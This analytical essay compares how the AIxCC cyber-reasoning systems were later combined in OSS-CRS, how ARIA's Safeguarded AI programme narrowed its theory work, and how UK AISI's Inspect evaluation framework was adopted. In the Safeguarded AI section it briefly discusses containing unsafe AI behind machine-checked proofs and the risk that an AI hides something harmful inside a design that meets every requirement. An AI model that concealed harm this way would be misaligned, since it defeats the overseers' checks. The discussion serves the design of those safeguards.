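The systems had little in common internally. Atlantis ran several independent bug finders and eight repair agents. RoboDuck relied mainly on language-model agents that proposed suspected bugs and then tried to confirm them. FuzzingBrain tried 23 strategies, each in its own Python script, and AI had written over 90 per cent of its code. Lacrosse assigned work through a program written in Lisp, a language from the 1950s.

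The teams were kept apart, so Conway would have expected their designs not to fit together. Even OpenSSF, which advised the organisers, had no contact with the teams until after the final.

The separation also had benefits. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the slides for a talk at the final, describes the second version of Buttercup as "essentially a from-scratch rebuild", partly to make it more reliable and easier to scale. If DARPA had fixed a common internal design after the semifinal, it might have tied the team to code it wanted to discard. But DARPA could have supplied some of the routine software, such as tools for tracking what each system spent on language models, without restricting how anyone looked for bugs.

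### Why outsiders could not run the systems

By March 2026 all seven systems had been public for more than half a year, but hardly anyone outside the original teams could use them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the released code and found three reasons.

First, each of the seven teams had built its own version of the same infrastructure, including software to limit spending on language models and to rebuild a project to test a repair. Five had chosen the same program, LiteLLM, to pass requests to the models, but each built its own budget controls around it. When a model provider changes its interface, each team has to update its own copy.

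The second reason was that the systems depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it used Azure to add or remove machines during a run. Three other teams released versions that run on an ordinary computer, and a fourth published instructions for running its system on one.

Finally, none of the systems had an interface for using a single component elsewhere. Someone who wanted to pair Atlantis's fuzzer with Buttercup's repair software would have had to rebuild one inside the other.

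| System | Separately built container images | Software for coordinating the parts | Can it run on one machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 9 or more | Kafka, PostgreSQL, Redis | No |
| Buttercup | 14 or more | Redis, MongoDB | Yes, later version |
| RoboDuck | 1 | SQLite | Yes, later version |
| FuzzingBrain | 4 | None listed | Yes, later version |
| Artiphishell | 53 | RabbitMQ, PostgreSQL, Neo4j | With a later guide |
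| BugBuster | 16 | RabbitMQ, PostgreSQL, Redis | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 or more | RabbitMQ | No |

Chin and colleagues include members of Team Atlanta, and they were introducing a framework meant to solve these problems, so they had a reason to make the problems look serious. The first two problems are easy to confirm from the code. The third is more a matter of degree. FuzzingBrain's strategies are standalone scripts with few dependencies, so extracting one is presumably much easier than extracting part of Atlantis. Even with Atlantis, Chin and colleagues extracted three parts within days.

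### How OSS-CRS works

OSS-CRS is a platform for running components taken from different systems. Because it provides a common interface, it needs about one adapter per system, or more if several components come from the same system. It accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, which was the one thing the teams already shared.

The user picks a project and writes one configuration file. A simplified version might look like this:

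```yaml
atlantis-java-main:      # looks for bugs
  cpuset: "4-7"
  memory: "16G"
  llm_budget: 50
crs-claude-code:         # writes repairs
  cpuset: "8-11"
  memory: "16G"
  llm_budget: 10
```

Each component here gets four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. The bug finder may spend $50 on language models and the repair component $10. The user then gives three commands:

1. *Prepare* builds the containers that hold each component's own tools. They contain nothing specific to the project, so the user can keep them for the next one.
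2. *Build-target* compiles the project, adding whatever monitoring code each component needs.
3. *Run* starts all the components at once.

Every container also includes a small library, libCRS, with commands for tasks that every team had previously programmed for itself. After a repair component writes a fix, one command rebuilds the project with it, another reruns the proof to check whether the crash is gone, and a third runs the project's own tests. The component doesn't need its own code for compiling the project, which may use any of half a dozen build systems.

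Components send all their language model requests through one proxy, a program that forwards them to the model providers. The proxy gives each component its own key, tracks the cost, and rejects further requests when the money runs out. Chin and colleagues note that without such controls a single system can spend more than $1,000 an hour. Equal limits also make comparisons fairer, since a component that finds a bug for $50 is more useful than one that needs $500.

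Each component saves its results in its own folder, and the platform copies them to a shared folder that the others can read. Components cannot send each other messages. When the bug finder in the example discovers an input that crashes the program, the repair component finds that input in the shared folder and starts on a fix. If the bug finder then breaks down, the repair component carries on, which would have been useful in the final.

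The platform names each file after a code calculated from its contents, so identical inputs appear only once. Different inputs that trigger the same bug still appear separately. In May 2026, OSS-CRS gained a separate triage stage to group these, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026).

In the contest, several teams' language models chose new test inputs using data from the teams' fuzzers on which parts of a program the tests had already reached. OSS-CRS components share only finished results, so such data stays inside each component. A fuzzer from one team can still pass test inputs to another team's agent, but the two cannot work together as closely as parts designed by one team.

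Chin and colleagues had first tried an even less intrusive approach, running each complete system unchanged inside a container. They gave this up because nested containers made it hard to limit resources, reuse earlier builds or find faults.

### The March and August versions

The March version had five components: three bug finders from Atlantis, a standard fuzzer, and one that used Claude Code to write repairs. Its developers ran the Atlantis bug finders on eight projects using a single computer, with a limit of 24 hours and $50 for each. They reported ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. This was good evidence that Atlantis could work without its 20 virtual machines, although the developers had dropped some of its less productive parts.

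In August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at a security workshop. By then they had ported components from every finalist, which answered the objection that the framework might suit only their own system. But the bug count had fallen to seven, in six projects, and one was of high severity. As of March, maintainers had not responded to six of the ten reports, so they may have rejected some of them since. Atlantis found all seven bugs, so the August results don't show how well the other teams' components work in the framework.

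The framework includes "components from every finalist," but few from some of them. In about May 2026, OpenSSF's list of available components had 39 entries. Seven came from Shellphish, but Buttercup and Lacrosse each had only one, a tool for generating a fuzzer's starting inputs. Nobody had added Buttercup's repair software, so users still could not make the pairing that Chin and colleagues had used to explain why the framework was needed.

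There is some evidence that combining components helps with repairs. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks 2026) reports that OSS-CRS's developers reviewed 630 AI-written repairs by hand and found that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check. Such a repair might stop the crash without removing its cause, or change the program's behaviour in a way that its tests don't cover. When the developers collected repairs from several components and selected those most likely to be correct, the results matched or beat those of the best single component. The evidence for combining bug finders is weaker. The March paper showed that results could pass from one component to another, but left the question of how much this improved performance to later work.

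### Who maintains it, and who uses it

OpenSSF, which is part of the Linux Foundation, accepted OSS-CRS in April 2026 as a sandbox project, its category for early-stage work. OpenSSF provides a neutral home and a regular meeting, but the Georgia Tech researchers who created the framework seem to do most of the programming. A few outsiders have contributed small improvements, such as safer handling of passwords for model providers. In late July, code from MIT Lincoln Laboratory was waiting for review, and OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) list the review under one developer's "personal backlog", which suggests that the project probably doesn't have several active maintainers.

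The original systems are less well maintained. In May 2026 slides, also titled *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) described the finalists' released code as "largely unmaintained". Two of the seven projects were still active, two had been archived and three showed no activity. OSS-CRS may therefore preserve some techniques that would otherwise be lost.

Chin's slides list the intended users of OSS-CRS as maintainers of open-source projects, security engineers and researchers. Researchers have made some use of it. Zhang and colleagues, whose group included people from rival teams, used two Atlantis components from OSS-CRS to study the contest. Team Atlanta itself has done most of the reported bug hunting, and Diecks reports that it had found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects by April. There is little public evidence that maintainers run OSS-CRS on their own projects.

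DARPA also still has some influence, because after the final it offered the teams further rewards for showing that their systems worked on real projects. It is therefore too early to judge adoption after funding ends. The signs so far are modest, and the systems did not need to be combined to be useful. FuzzingBrain alone found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects after the contest, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. That is more than Team Atlanta had reported with OSS-CRS, although the two teams may have counted bugs differently and put in very different amounts of effort.

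### Have better models made the systems unnecessary?

The contest systems used language models that are now more than a year old. Models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In six months Anthropic's models had flagged more than 29,000 suspected vulnerabilities in important open-source projects, of which its staff had reviewed only about 6,000.

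The new service, OSS Scanner, leaves out that review. Projects that opt in get regular free scans, and the model's reports go straight to them. Anthropic's web page for the service, *OSS Scanner*, says it is for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The service is much more convenient for maintainers than OSS-CRS because they don't have to install anything or pay for a model.

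An OSS-CRS developer searched for bugs both inside and outside the framework and described the framework's gaps in July 2026, in OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026). Security researchers often look for one kind of bug across many projects, and an agent running outside the framework can do that. OSS-CRS works on one chosen project at a time, cannot resume an interrupted search and does not carry what it has learned from one project to the next.

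They have also added general-purpose agents to the framework. Ten of the 39 components are wrappers around coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, five for finding bugs and five for fixing them. These agents suit a common interface because the platform's checks and spending limits still work when a component changes.

Better models have probably made the finalists' specialised bug finders less necessary. The case for shared checking is stronger, because the bottleneck is now sorting good reports from bad ones. The maintainers of curl closed their bug bounty in January 2026 after AI-written reports overwhelmed them. A report with a working proof of the bug and a tested fix takes less time to assess, although a person still has to read the fix. But a capable agent can build a project and run its tests without libCRS, so even this part of the framework may lose some of its value.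 The framework would still be useful for comparing agents under the same limits and preventing any one of them from overspending.

The missing evidence is a direct comparison between a current model working alone and a combination of components on the same budget. Team Atlanta's test set, CRSBench, could provide this comparison. However, many of its problems come from the contest, whose code is now public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The comparison would be more convincing if an independent group ran it on new flaws.

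### Do coding agents make porting cheap?

If AI agents can write the adapters, a funder might worry less about incompatible designs and leave integration until the end. Porting the systems to OSS-CRS seems like a good test of this idea, but its developers have not reported using agents to do it. They do report how long some of the work took: about three person-days for one Atlantis bug finder, more than four for another, and about one each for the third and for the Claude Code repair component.

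OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) record that by 20 April, about six weeks after the March paper, the developers had integrated bug-finding components from all the finalists. That is fast, but they may have started some of the work earlier, and they have not published the hours spent on the other teams' code. The Atlantis figures are also favourable, because the people who ported it had helped build it, whereas someone new would first have had to learn how it worked.

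Much of the work looks suitable for an agent. The developers wrote configuration files, replaced calls to the contest's interface with libCRS commands and reorganised how each component built its containers. They mostly left the bug-finding methods unchanged. An agent could check its own work by running the ported component on a program with a known bug, but a component can pass that check and still find fewer bugs than it used to. In early April the developers listed "some sort of quality baseline" for new components as unfinished work, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026).

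Agents have more clearly begun to reduce the work of preparing new projects. In March, Chin and colleagues treated writing a harness for a project outside OSS-Fuzz as beyond the framework's scope. By June, according to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), the developers had a working proposal for Claude Code to write new harnesses and pass them to the bug-finding components. The example used a project already in OSS-Fuzz, so the proposal does not yet remove the original limit.

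Cheaper adapters would change the economics only modestly. In the invented example from the start, free adapters would raise the best number of teams only from 8 to 10, because the funder would still have to pay the teams. The three Atlantis ports took a little over eight person-days in total, very little compared with a two-year contest, so agents could not have saved much even by doing all the porting.

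Designing the framework and keeping it running cost more than the individual ports. Agents may help with that too, but someone still has to decide what the components should exchange and whether a ported one works as well as the original. Porting Buttercup's missing repair software would be a good trial. Its developers know how it performed in the contest, so they could have an agent port it, record the time and cost, and compare the repairs it produces before and after the port.

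## Safeguarded AI: the UK programme that planned one theory from 22 projects

In Safeguarded AI, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to combine mathematical theories before most of them existed, whereas the developers of OSS-CRS were connecting programs that already ran. ARIA, a government funder modelled on DARPA, paid 22 projects to work on the theories and planned to turn the results into one long document.

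By the end of 2025 the programme had given up on combining all 22 projects into one theory. It had also cancelled an £18 million award in another part of the £59 million programme because commercial AI had improved faster than expected. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge whether others will adopt its work after the funding ends.

### Checking an AI's work by proof

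David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, aimed to contain unsafe AI rather than prove that an AI is safe. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they build a strong enough container. Inside the container, the AI designs something useful and writes a proof that the design meets stated requirements. People take the design out only after a computer has checked the proof.

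The programme's approach requires a world model, a specification and a proof certificate. The world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves. The specification states what must or must not happen. The certificate is evidence, which a computer can check quickly, that the design meets the specification in any world that fits the model.

Here is an invented example. An electricity grid should run at 50 hertz, and a large battery can push the frequency back when it drifts. Let x be the deviation from 50 hertz in a given second, u the battery's correction and w the disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The world model is

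$$x_{t+1} = x_t - u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.05$$

and the specification is that the deviation never exceeds 0.2 hertz in either direction. Suppose the AI proposes a controller that always corrects half the deviation. Its certificate can be a single number, 0.1. If the deviation is at most 0.1 now, the controller cuts it to at most 0.05, the disturbance adds at most 0.05, and the new deviation is again at most 0.1. A grid that starts within 0.1 hertz therefore stays there and never gets near 0.2.

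Anyone can check that argument in a minute. Finding such a number for a real grid may be very hard, especially if the controller is a neural network, so ARIA wanted AI to search for the number and a small, trusted program to check the argument.

Real disturbances have no firm limit. Suppose engineers know only that the chance of a disturbance above 0.05 in any one second is at most one in a billion. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chance of leaving the safe range in a day is at most 86,400 in a billion, or about one in 11,600. This bound holds for every pattern of disturbances consistent with what the engineers know, even if one disturbance makes the next more likely. ARIA wanted guarantees like this one, which cover a whole class of models and don't require knowing the exact probabilities.

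A proof is only as good as the model and the specification, as HACMS showed when a vehicle with a poor model of its brakes hit obstacles. Dalrymple also worried that an AI could hide something harmful in a design that met every requirement. He proposed adding tiebreakers, perhaps 50 of them, such as requiring the smoothest possible shape, until only one design qualified, so the AI would have no choices left to abuse. He guessed that tasks people could specify this tightly account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

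### The theory call of April 2024

Few funders have described a portfolio phase and a convergence phase as plainly as ARIA did in its call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for an exploratory first phase until September 2025 and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It planned to decide in March 2025 which teams would continue, then spend about £1.9 million on a second year of work on "a single cohesive solution".

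That solution was to be a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people, and later AI systems, would write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. One of the funded researchers would be the lead author, and other teams would turn the definition into professional software. ARIA hoped it would be as influential as Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL and most business databases.

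The languages had a lot to cover. ARIA wanted them to represent many or all of about 20 kinds of model, from differential equations and Markov chains to multiplayer games and large language models. They also had to:

- handle known probabilities alongside uncertainty that nobody can put a number on;
- join models of different kinds into one;
- describe a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box;
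- let someone change one component and redo only a small part of the proof.

ARIA wanted each team to choose a problem that the final solution would plausibly need to solve, whatever that solution turned out to be, rather than attempt all of this. ARIA knew that researchers in different branches of modelling were often unfamiliar with each other's ideas, and saw that as part of the problem. It expected the teams to meet every quarter and spend substantial time making their work more compatible. The lead author had to deliver a document, but the call gave them no power to make anyone else change a definition.

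### Scoring teams on whether others used their work

ARIA did have one tool for encouraging compromise. Twice a year, it would ask all the researchers in confidence about each other's teams: whether a team was using other teams' results, whether other teams were using its results, how collaborative its peers found it, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work.

The answers were supposed to approximate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a member contributes to a group. It is the amount the member adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Suppose a modelling language and a method of proof are worth nothing separately and 10 together. Whichever joins second is credited with all 10, so each averages 5. A team that did unglamorous work that others depended on would get proper credit if its peers noticed that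 work.

The survey was a sensible response to Conway's observation that design groups rarely compromise unless they have to. The companies in DARPA's supercomputing programme had no such incentive to use parts of each other's languages. But three of the four questions were about the other funded teams, who already had a reason to cooperate, so a good score would be weak evidence that outsiders wanted the work. ARIA also planned to run the survey during the exploratory phase, when the case for parallel teams depends on them staying fairly independent. A team with a promising idea that nobody else could use yet might have scored badly.

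ARIA funded 22 projects, although it had expected no more than 16. If it kept to the first-year budget, the average project got about £160,000. The six extra projects also nearly doubled the number of pairs of projects to reconcile.

### Why the theories did not fit together

The grid shows the difficulty. One way to describe a storm and its aftermath is a Petri net, which tracks pools of things and the events that use them up or produce them. Amar Hadzihasanovic's project at Tallinn University of Technology was about Petri nets. The battery example is closer to a Moore machine, which has an internal state, takes inputs and produces an output that depends on the state. In simplified form:

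```text
Petri net:      broken line + free crew  -->  working line + free crew

Moore machine:  next deviation = deviation - correction + disturbance
                output         = deviation
```

Two Petri nets connect by sharing a pool, such as repair crews that serve two regions, with neither region acting as sender or receiver. Two Moore machines connect in one direction, with one machine's output becoming the other's input. Someone who wants to know how slow repairs affect the frequency has to join the two descriptions, and must first decide what it means to connect a pool of crews to a stream of numbers.

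According to the project descriptions in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Nobuko Yoshida's team at Oxford worked on systems whose components communicate according to a set protocol. Ohad Kammar's team at Edinburgh used quasi-Borel spaces, a mathematical setting for probabilistic programs that can treat whole functions as random. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) reports that Kammar's team hoped either to embed the other formalisms in quasi-Borel spaces or to do the reverse, for example where the exact probabilities were unknown. Friendly meetings could not settle which formalism should contain the others, because the team whose formalism was chosen would have to change its work much less than the other teams.

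David Jaz Myers, of the institute Topos Research UK, had a proposal that avoided choosing one formalism as the container. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, leave Petri nets and Moore machines as they are and describe what the two have in common. For each kind of system, a mathematician has to specify four things:

1. The interfaces, meaning what a system exposes to the outside.
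2. The interactions, meaning the ways of wiring interfaces together to build a larger system.
3. The systems that have each interface.
4. The maps between systems, such as the one that relates a detailed model to a simpler version of it.

The theory also requires wiring and mapping to be compatible. If an engineer has a simplified model of each power station and wires these models together in the same way as the detailed ones, the result is a simplified model of the whole grid, and the engineer doesn't have to work out separately how it relates to the detailed model. The theory is "double" because it covers both interactions and maps, and "operadic" refers to mathematical rules for combining many parts into one.

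This is a common interface for theories, and the adapter for each formalism is a demonstration that the formalism fits. But Petri nets and Moore machines keep their own interfaces and ways of wiring, so fitting both into the theory does not by itself connect the repair crews to the frequency. Somebody still has to construct that link, though the theory helps by specifying what it must preserve.

Myers had started on this well before ARIA's programme. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, traces the central idea to a 2021 paper and an unpublished 2023 book. It credits the 2025 paper with solving a technical problem in the earlier versions and offers another way to understand that solution. So the foundations were still changing in July 2026, two months before the final document was due.

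### From 22 projects to one theory

Myers's theory became the favourite early. On 3 February 2025, David Corfield, a philosopher who led another of the 22 projects, told an audience that it was "at the centre of our approach" (*Category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield 2025). The contracts were then about five months old, and ARIA was not due to decide on the second phase until March.

The best public account of what followed is *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025), by John Baez, a mathematician who helped invent much of the mathematics involved but chose not to take part. In August 2025, he discussed the programme with some of its members, one of whom thought it was the part of AI that could "realistically be transformative (for the better!)" fairly soon. In November, about 60 of its researchers met for a week near his home in Edinburgh.

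Baez then reported on the blog Azimuth that Myers was supposed to have integrated all the formalisms, which "would be a huge job", but that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), all but a few teams were now cut off from the main project and could do whatever they wanted. The main project had three parts:

- a "categorical core", software for programming with the concepts of category theory, the branch of mathematics that most of these teams used;
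- Myers's double operadic theory;
- example applications, one of which was a tool for building Petri nets.

Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole system by September 2026. Baez apologised for any errors and admitted he had not talked to enough people.

ARIA had always meant to narrow the work in the second year, and had budgeted about half as much money for it. But instead of merging the results of 22 projects, as it had planned, ARIA selected one framework and asked a small group to develop it. The selected theory can still accommodate other teams' formalisms, but those teams no longer have to make theirs fit.

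The project list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* probably shows which grants are running, not who is working on the main theory. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Baez, even though it still marked 15 of the 22 theory projects as active in August 2026 and seven as closed. ARIA had already marked several of the same projects as closed on 6 November 2025, two weeks before Baez's post. One was Jade Master's, yet Baez named Master as the person building the Petri net application. A researcher can evidently stay in the main effort after their project is marked closed, and presumably can also leave it while their project is still marked active.

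There was no public sign of the 300-page document by early December 2026. In July, Dalrymple had told The Cognitive Revolution that the work was on schedule and the document would come out in September. On 24 September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as an "intended output", though ARIA may not have updated the page. A delay of a few months would be normal for a long piece of mathematics, but it matters more than usual here because other teams are supposed to build software from the definition and have only until the end of 2027.

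### The cancelled £18 million award

The original programme had a separate machine-learning part. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the total budget, to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. That organisation would train AI systems to write world models, search for proofs and produce controllers with certificates. ARIA first paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

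ARIA then stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought most of the abilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. When he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, one of the colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed to stop it.

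Nora Ammann, formerly the programme's technical specialist, later replaced Dalrymple as director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised programme thesis of May 2026, assigns the £18 million to the toolkit instead. Ammann gives a second reason for the new direction. The programme had originally hoped that a successful demonstration would build international agreement to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that uses proofs to check the AI's output. By 2026 such an agreement looked less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

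Dalrymple was blunter after leaving. In 2022 he estimated that his approach would take five to ten years, but he now thinks it needed to be ready by now to keep dangerous AI from being deployed. He also thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chips has ended any hope of a general slowdown. He still sees a use for the tools, but expects their main users to be well-behaved AI systems that need to prove things to each other.

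The table compares the two plans.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan or position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | One definition drawn from all the funded projects | One selected framework, which other modelling languages can fit into |
| Software platform | A professional implementation of the theory | A database that stores and checks proofs for many AI agents at once; early code exists |
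| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled; use commercial models |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecoms | Security software first, physical systems later |

### The new thesis and the new call

Ammann's thesis sets the theory a more abstract aim, to provide a "meta-ontology", a common base for building a modelling language for each application and then combining those languages. Ammann argues that choosing any existing language would limit what the programme could model.

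The programme has shifted more of its ambition to the software. Ammann expects AI agents to write proofs far larger than any that exist, and thinks today's proof software, designed for people, won't handle them. In the planned platform, each agent works on its own copy of a shared database. The database accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, and rechecks only what a change affects. Dalrymple said work had begun on such a database, called Kolm. Other teams are designing ways for people to inspect specifications and assumptions, because these are the parts people can still get wrong once a computer checks the proofs.

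ARIA is no longer waiting for any of this before starting on applications. It is looking for "Blue Teams" to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do more of the proving than people could by hand. The programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, shows the call still open in December 2026, with proposals reviewed every quarter. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central red-team partner will attack each verified system. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for an application had been a verified firewall for power stations and water systems that now send their control signals over the internet.

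This closely follows HACMS, which Ammann cites as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, was also ARIA's incoming chief executive when the agency announced the change. The cycles are much shorter than the 18-month phases of HACMS, so a team that is verifying the wrong property should find out sooner.

### Was ARIA right to change course?

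Cancelling the machine-learning award looks like a good decision. ARIA avoided committing almost a third of its budget to something it no longer expected to need, and it cancelled before choosing a winner, when stopping was easier. Within a year, general-purpose commercial models were writing very large formal proofs without ARIA's help.

ARIA had wanted a non-profit with strict security to develop these abilities, but the decision left it dependent on companies whose priorities it does not control. It hopes those companies will train their models on its open-source tools. They may, but they already have plenty of problems to practise on in established proof languages. Skill at writing proofs is also only part of what the award was for. Another part was training a neural network to run a grid safely, with a certificate, and commercial models have not obviously made that work unnecessary.

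The case for narrowing the theory is that one researcher could hardly have reconciled so many formalisms in a year, and a few authors who already agree are much more likely to finish a coherent document. The wide search was also cheap. The two theory phases together had a budget of about £5.4 million, 9 per cent of the programme's total. The teams that left the main project remained free to publish, and some of their results may prove useful even if they never enter the common framework.

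The case against ARIA's decision is that it narrowed the field before it had a way to compare the theories. In its 2024 call, ARIA expected a solution to emerge from trying different approaches on test problems, and said better measures would become possible once the applications teams had supplied such problems. Myers's theory was already central by February 2025, long before anyone could have modelled the same grid in rival frameworks and compared the results. It may well be the best choice, but ARIA has not published a comparison, and a theory that already existed when the programme began had a head start over ideas that researchers had to develop within a year.

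The two halves of the new programme may also end up working separately. Ammann wants the applications teams to "apply current capability", which is reasonable if they are to deliver anything by 2027. They will presumably use existing proof software, and each successful project will give them less reason to switch to ARIA's. The programme could then end without anyone having needed the toolkit. Ammann lists who will maintain it afterwards as an open question.

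I think ARIA was right to give up on merging 22 theories, and that its main mistake was funding more teams than planned without deciding how to compare them. A single shared test problem in the first quarter, even one as small as the battery, would have shown which formalisms could describe it and what it took to connect them.

### Does anyone need new proof software?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) seriously challenged the assumption behind the new platform. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which the computer runs, and the work uncovered bugs that people had missed for years.

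The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, the service whose format the AI Cyber Challenge used. Unlike a fuzzer, which can miss an input that causes a crash, a proof covers every input within its limits. For 239 of the libraries' harnesses, Claude proved that the program would finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and assume a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux.

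*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs 375 times as long as the seL4 proof, which took its developers 11 person-years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, so the two must be counting different things. Keles adds that Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a decades-old proof language. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days in Lean, another established language.

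So the claim that existing software cannot handle proofs on this scale now looks doubtful. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is one connected proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems, so it is a better test of many agents working together than the 123 libraries, which were mostly separate jobs. A better argument for a new database is that programmers alter a library every week, and each alteration can break proofs that depended on the old code, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem will stay the same. If Kolm can keep a very large proof up to date much more efficiently than Lean or Rocq, it will have a clear purpose, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

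Kolm's designers at least plan to make it easier to try, by letting people call it from inside Lean and letting it accept theorems that Lean has already checked. A Lean user could then test Kolm on one difficult step without abandoning existing work. Early users of MPI had a similar benefit because they could replace their message calls and keep the rest of the program.

The October proofs are much weaker evidence against the new theory. Nearly every program should have the property "the program does not crash", and nobody needs to consult a stakeholder to write it down. It is also much weaker than correctness, because an image library could never crash and still display the wrong picture. The seL4 proof, though far shorter, established that the kernel does what its specification says. For an electricity grid, people would have to decide what counts as safe, describe the weather, the repair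 crews and the machinery, and put limits on what they don't know. Claude's proofs involved no continuous physics or unknown probabilities, which ARIA's theorists were hired to deal with.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification, building the model and choosing the right formalism. They work for a company that sells help with these tasks, but Draper's attacks on the HACMS vehicles support their argument, because the attacks succeeded where the specifications were wrong. If they are right, the theory and the tools for inspecting specifications are now the most valuable parts of ARIA's programme, and the proof database is the part that most needs justification.

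A fair trial would give two groups the same regional grid to model, the same AI and the same budget. One group would build the model directly in Lean, and the other would use Myers's theory and ARIA's platform. Both would then have to replace a power station in the model, add a neighbouring region that someone else had modelled, and repair their proofs. If the second group finished much sooner, outsiders would have a reason to learn a difficult new theory. ARIA has about a year left to run this trial.

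## Inspect and the shared software for testing AI models

ARIA is designing its toolkit before anyone depends on it. Another UK government body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had to test new AI models from the start, so its staff wrote an evaluation framework called Inspect. The software runs tests on a model, supplies the tools the model may use and records its scores. UK AISI released it as open source in May 2024.

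UK AISI did not fund rival frameworks or plan a convergence phase. Other organisations had already built frameworks for their own work, and some later switched to Inspect voluntarily.

JJ Allaire, who had worked on the statistics software RStudio, led the development of Inspect. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) presented the software as a way to encourage collaboration on AI safety testing, especially in the public sector.

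### One test item, from prompt to score

An Inspect test has up to four main parts. The dataset holds the questions and their correct answers. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model, and the scorer judges that answer. If the model needs to run commands, a sandbox gives it an isolated computer to run them on. A short test, simplified from an example in UK AISI's guide, looks like this:

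```python
@task
def find_password():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("puzzles.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[bash()], attempts=3),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
    )
```

Suppose the first item in the dataset asks the model to find a password hidden on a computer, and the correct answer is "blue-heron-42". Inspect handles the item in five steps:

1. It reads the item and keeps the correct answer from the model.
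2. It starts a fresh container with the password hidden in one of the files.
3. The solver sends the model the question and tells it that it can use *bash*, a tool for typing commands. If the model asks to list the files, Inspect runs that command in the container and returns the output. This continues until the model submits an answer.
4. The scorer checks whether "blue-heron-42" appears anywhere in the answer. If it doesn't, the model may try again, up to three attempts in all.
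5. Inspect records whether the model succeeded, along with every message, command and output, so that a researcher can later see what happened.

A researcher can replace any of these parts and keep the others. In the introductory example from UK AISI, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. This test needs no sandbox, but it needs a different scorer, because the one in the password test would accept "the bucket, not the pantry" for containing the word "pantry". The example therefore uses a language model to judge the answer.

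The sandbox is the hardest part to build. UK AISI found that existing sandboxes might let an agent run Python code safely but keep it from using files or the internet, so its engineers wrote their own sandbox plugins for Inspect.

### Why Apollo and METR gave up their own frameworks

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of test items on its own framework before it switched to Inspect. It made the switch by February 2025, after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains the decision in unusual detail.

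Apollo had several reasons to stay with its own software. It fitted Apollo's work closely, and Apollo's developers could add features whenever they wanted. It also did more than Inspect to catch mistakes in which code mixes up different kinds of data. Moving the existing tests to Inspect might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

But Apollo expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that it would have taken Apollo months to build alone. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other frameworks. The trial eased Apollo's worries about losing control, because Allaire's team often answered complex questions within hours and sometimes added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it.

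Apollo made the kind of compromise that Conway thought design groups avoid, but only after it had seen how the other group behaved. Apollo also stood to gain from switching even if no one else did, unlike most cancer centres deciding whether to join caGrid. It expected larger benefits if others followed.

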